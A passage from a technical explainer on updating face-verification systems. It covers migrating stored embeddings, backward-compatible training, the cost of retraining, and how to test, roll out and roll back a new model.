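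A company that has deleted the photos can run both networks for a while. When a courier next takes a selfie, the old network compares it with the old embedding. If they match, the new network creates a new embedding from the same selfie. As with other template updates, the company should require a higher score than usual for this match. Couriers who never return will still have only an old embedding.

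Replacing a database's embeddings gradually can make search results worse than not replacing them at all. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) tested this on searches for captions that match a photo. Results were worse than with the old model until about half the captions had new embeddings. A verification service can avoid this dip by recording which network made each person's embedding and using the same network for the new selfie.

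### Backward-compatible training

A developer can also train the new network so that its embeddings work with the old ones. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) sets out the usual test, in which comparing new embeddings with old ones should work better than comparing old ones with each other. The original method, by Shen and colleagues, uses the old network's classifier during training. If $W$ stands for the directions assigned to the people in the training data and $f$ for the network, the loss is

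$$L = L_{\text{ID}}(W_{\text{new}}, f_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{ID}}(W_{\text{old}}, f_{\text{new}})$$

The first term trains the new network as usual. The second also requires the network's embeddings to lie close to the old directions.

This reduces accuracy somewhat because the old network may have placed two people too close together. Suppose the old directions for two brothers have a similarity of 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. If each brother's new embedding must have a similarity of at least 0.99 to his old direction, it can move by only about 8 degrees, and the brothers' similarity can't fall below 0.74. If the requirement is relaxed to 0.95, their similarity can fall to 0.47. *Prototype Perturbation* therefore shifts the old directions before using them. *RELAY* (2026) describes another method, which sets elastic boundaries around the old directions.

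It is hard to say how much accuracy face verification would lose at a strict threshold by keeping the old embeddings. In the caption searches, a method that kept them found the right caption first 48.00% of the time, compared with 48.72% after replacing them all, and preserved 91% of the new model's improvement. That loss is small, but the experiment used a different task and an average measure, which can hide large differences at a strict threshold.

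Developers can also train a small converter between the two sets of embeddings. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites a method that kept 95% to 99% of the search performance of full replacement, but argues that if the operator eventually moves completely to the new model, reusing old embeddings only postpones the cost of replacing them. Postponing it can still be worthwhile if most users return within a year and supply new selfies anyway.

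### Gains from newer versions

Grother describes the progress in NIST's tests as "broad durable gains" and lists continued use of old algorithms as a risk. He illustrates this with the earlier example of two John Lennon photos taken about five years apart. For each algorithm, the table shows how often two strangers would score at least as high as the Lennon pair did.

| Algorithm | Year | Strangers scoring as high | Result |
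|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent (Thales) | 2014 | About 1 in 2 | Failed |
| NEC | 2014 | 1 in 500 | Failed |
| Idemia | 2024 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision | 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |

The older Cogent algorithm found essentially no evidence that the photos showed the same man. This is only one pair, presumably chosen for its large contrast. Grother's searches for his own portrait also suggest progress, since his strong matches included faces turned sideways by up to 60 degrees in 2023 and up to 90 degrees in 2026.

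The errors that remain mostly involve children, injuries, very poor pictures and long gaps between photos. An operator whose rejections come mainly from these cases may gain little from a new version. NIST's results on masked faces also showed that newer algorithms aren't always better in a particular condition.

Grother recommends contracts that make regular updates easy, whereas Biometric Update advises buyers to tie the contract to the exact version that NIST tested. A contract can combine the two by entitling the operator to new versions but letting the operator refuse any that have not yet passed the operator's own tests.

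### When an update pays for itself

Suppose a service handles 100,000 genuine checks a month and its false non-match rate (FNMR) rises from 1% to 2%. That adds 1,000 rejections a month. If each costs 5 dollars in staff time and lost business, the rise costs 5,000 dollars a month. An update that costs $C$ and reverses a rise of $\Delta$ pays for itself after

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,\Delta\,c}$$

months, where $n$ is the number of genuine checks a month and $c$ is the cost of a rejection. A 60,000-dollar update therefore takes a year. If it reverses only half the rise it takes two years, by which time new phones may have made another update necessary.

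The operator should first subtract the savings from a cheaper correction from the expected savings of retraining. If a 10,000-dollar change to the camera screen prevents 400 of the extra rejections, it pays for itself in five months. Retraining can then save at most 3,000 dollars a month, so recovering its cost takes at least 20 months.

This calculation leaves out fraud. If a new mask gets ten more impostors a month through the check, and each causes 1,000 dollars in losses, waiting costs 10,000 dollars a month. The operator probably shouldn't wait to be certain of that figure, because successful methods spread.

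No one appears to have published a rule for retraining face-verification models that has been tested on live systems. *When the Bill Falls* offers a cost model for deciding whether to switch embedding models, but it covers search systems. A fixed schedule is simple but can be wasteful. In the example, retraining every three months would cost 240,000 dollars a year to avoid rejections costing 60,000 dollars. Retraining after every drift alarm is also a poor rule, because an alarm may reflect the time of year or a faulty app update. A sensible compromise is to investigate after an alarm and retrain when confirmed errors cost more than the update.

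### Testing and releasing a new model

Before release, the developer needs to test the model separately under each important condition, such as dim light, each common phone, old reference photos and every known type of attack. Good overall results can hide a weakness in one condition. Incode reports that in NIST's search tests, its algorithm missed 0.38% of people in border photos and 6.81% in kiosk photos.

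The people in the test must not be in the training data, because Dai and colleagues' measurements imply that a threshold set on training faces would let in too many impostors. Incode keeps a second collection of about two million images of 800,000 people for testing. The company claims to match 98.5% of the selfies in this collection to the right document, compared with 90% for its closest competitor. The comparison favours Incode, because the images come from the same live service as its training data.

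The new network also needs its own threshold. Incode says it finds the lowest threshold with no false matches in its tests, then raises it by about 5%, for example from 0.500 to 0.525. The threshold then depends on the single highest-scoring pair labeled as two different people, which may be one person filed under two names. It is better to set the old and new networks to the same false match rate, using many independent pairs. Otherwise the new network may reject fewer people only because its threshold is looser.

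Next, the operator can run the new model alongside the old one, with only the old model's results affecting decisions. Suppose both process the same 100,000 genuine checks.

| | New model accepts | New model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old model accepts | 97,700 | 300 |
| Old model rejects | 1,100 | 900 |

The false non-match rate (FNMR) falls from 2% to 1.2%, but 300 people who would have passed now fail. The update is a clear improvement if those people are spread evenly, but if 200 of them have the same phone, the operator should fix that problem first.

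For a small group, the difference could be due to chance. If $b$ people are newly rejected and $c$ newly accepted, the operator can calculate

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

With 25 newly rejected cases and 12 newly accepted ones on one phone, $z$ is about 2.1. This is just above the usual limit of 1.96, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. An operator that checks many phones needs a higher limit, because more comparisons make it more likely that at least one will exceed 1.96 by chance.

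A silent comparison can't show whether people retry or give up, so the next step is to let the new model decide a small share of cases. The operator should assign each person, rather than each session, to one model, because a fraudster could otherwise retry until the weaker model handled the attempt. In a service with 100,000 genuine checks a month, a 1% trial covers 1,000. If the FNMR doubled from 1% to 2%, the operator would miss the change about 30% of the time after a month, even knowing who was genuine. A trial of this size is useful for finding serious faults before the operator expands it.

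The operator also has to be able to return to the old model, so it must keep the old network, its threshold and its stored embeddings until the new version has proved reliable. New users need embeddings from both networks during this period. Otherwise, everyone who joined after the release will have to enrol again if the operator returns to the old model.
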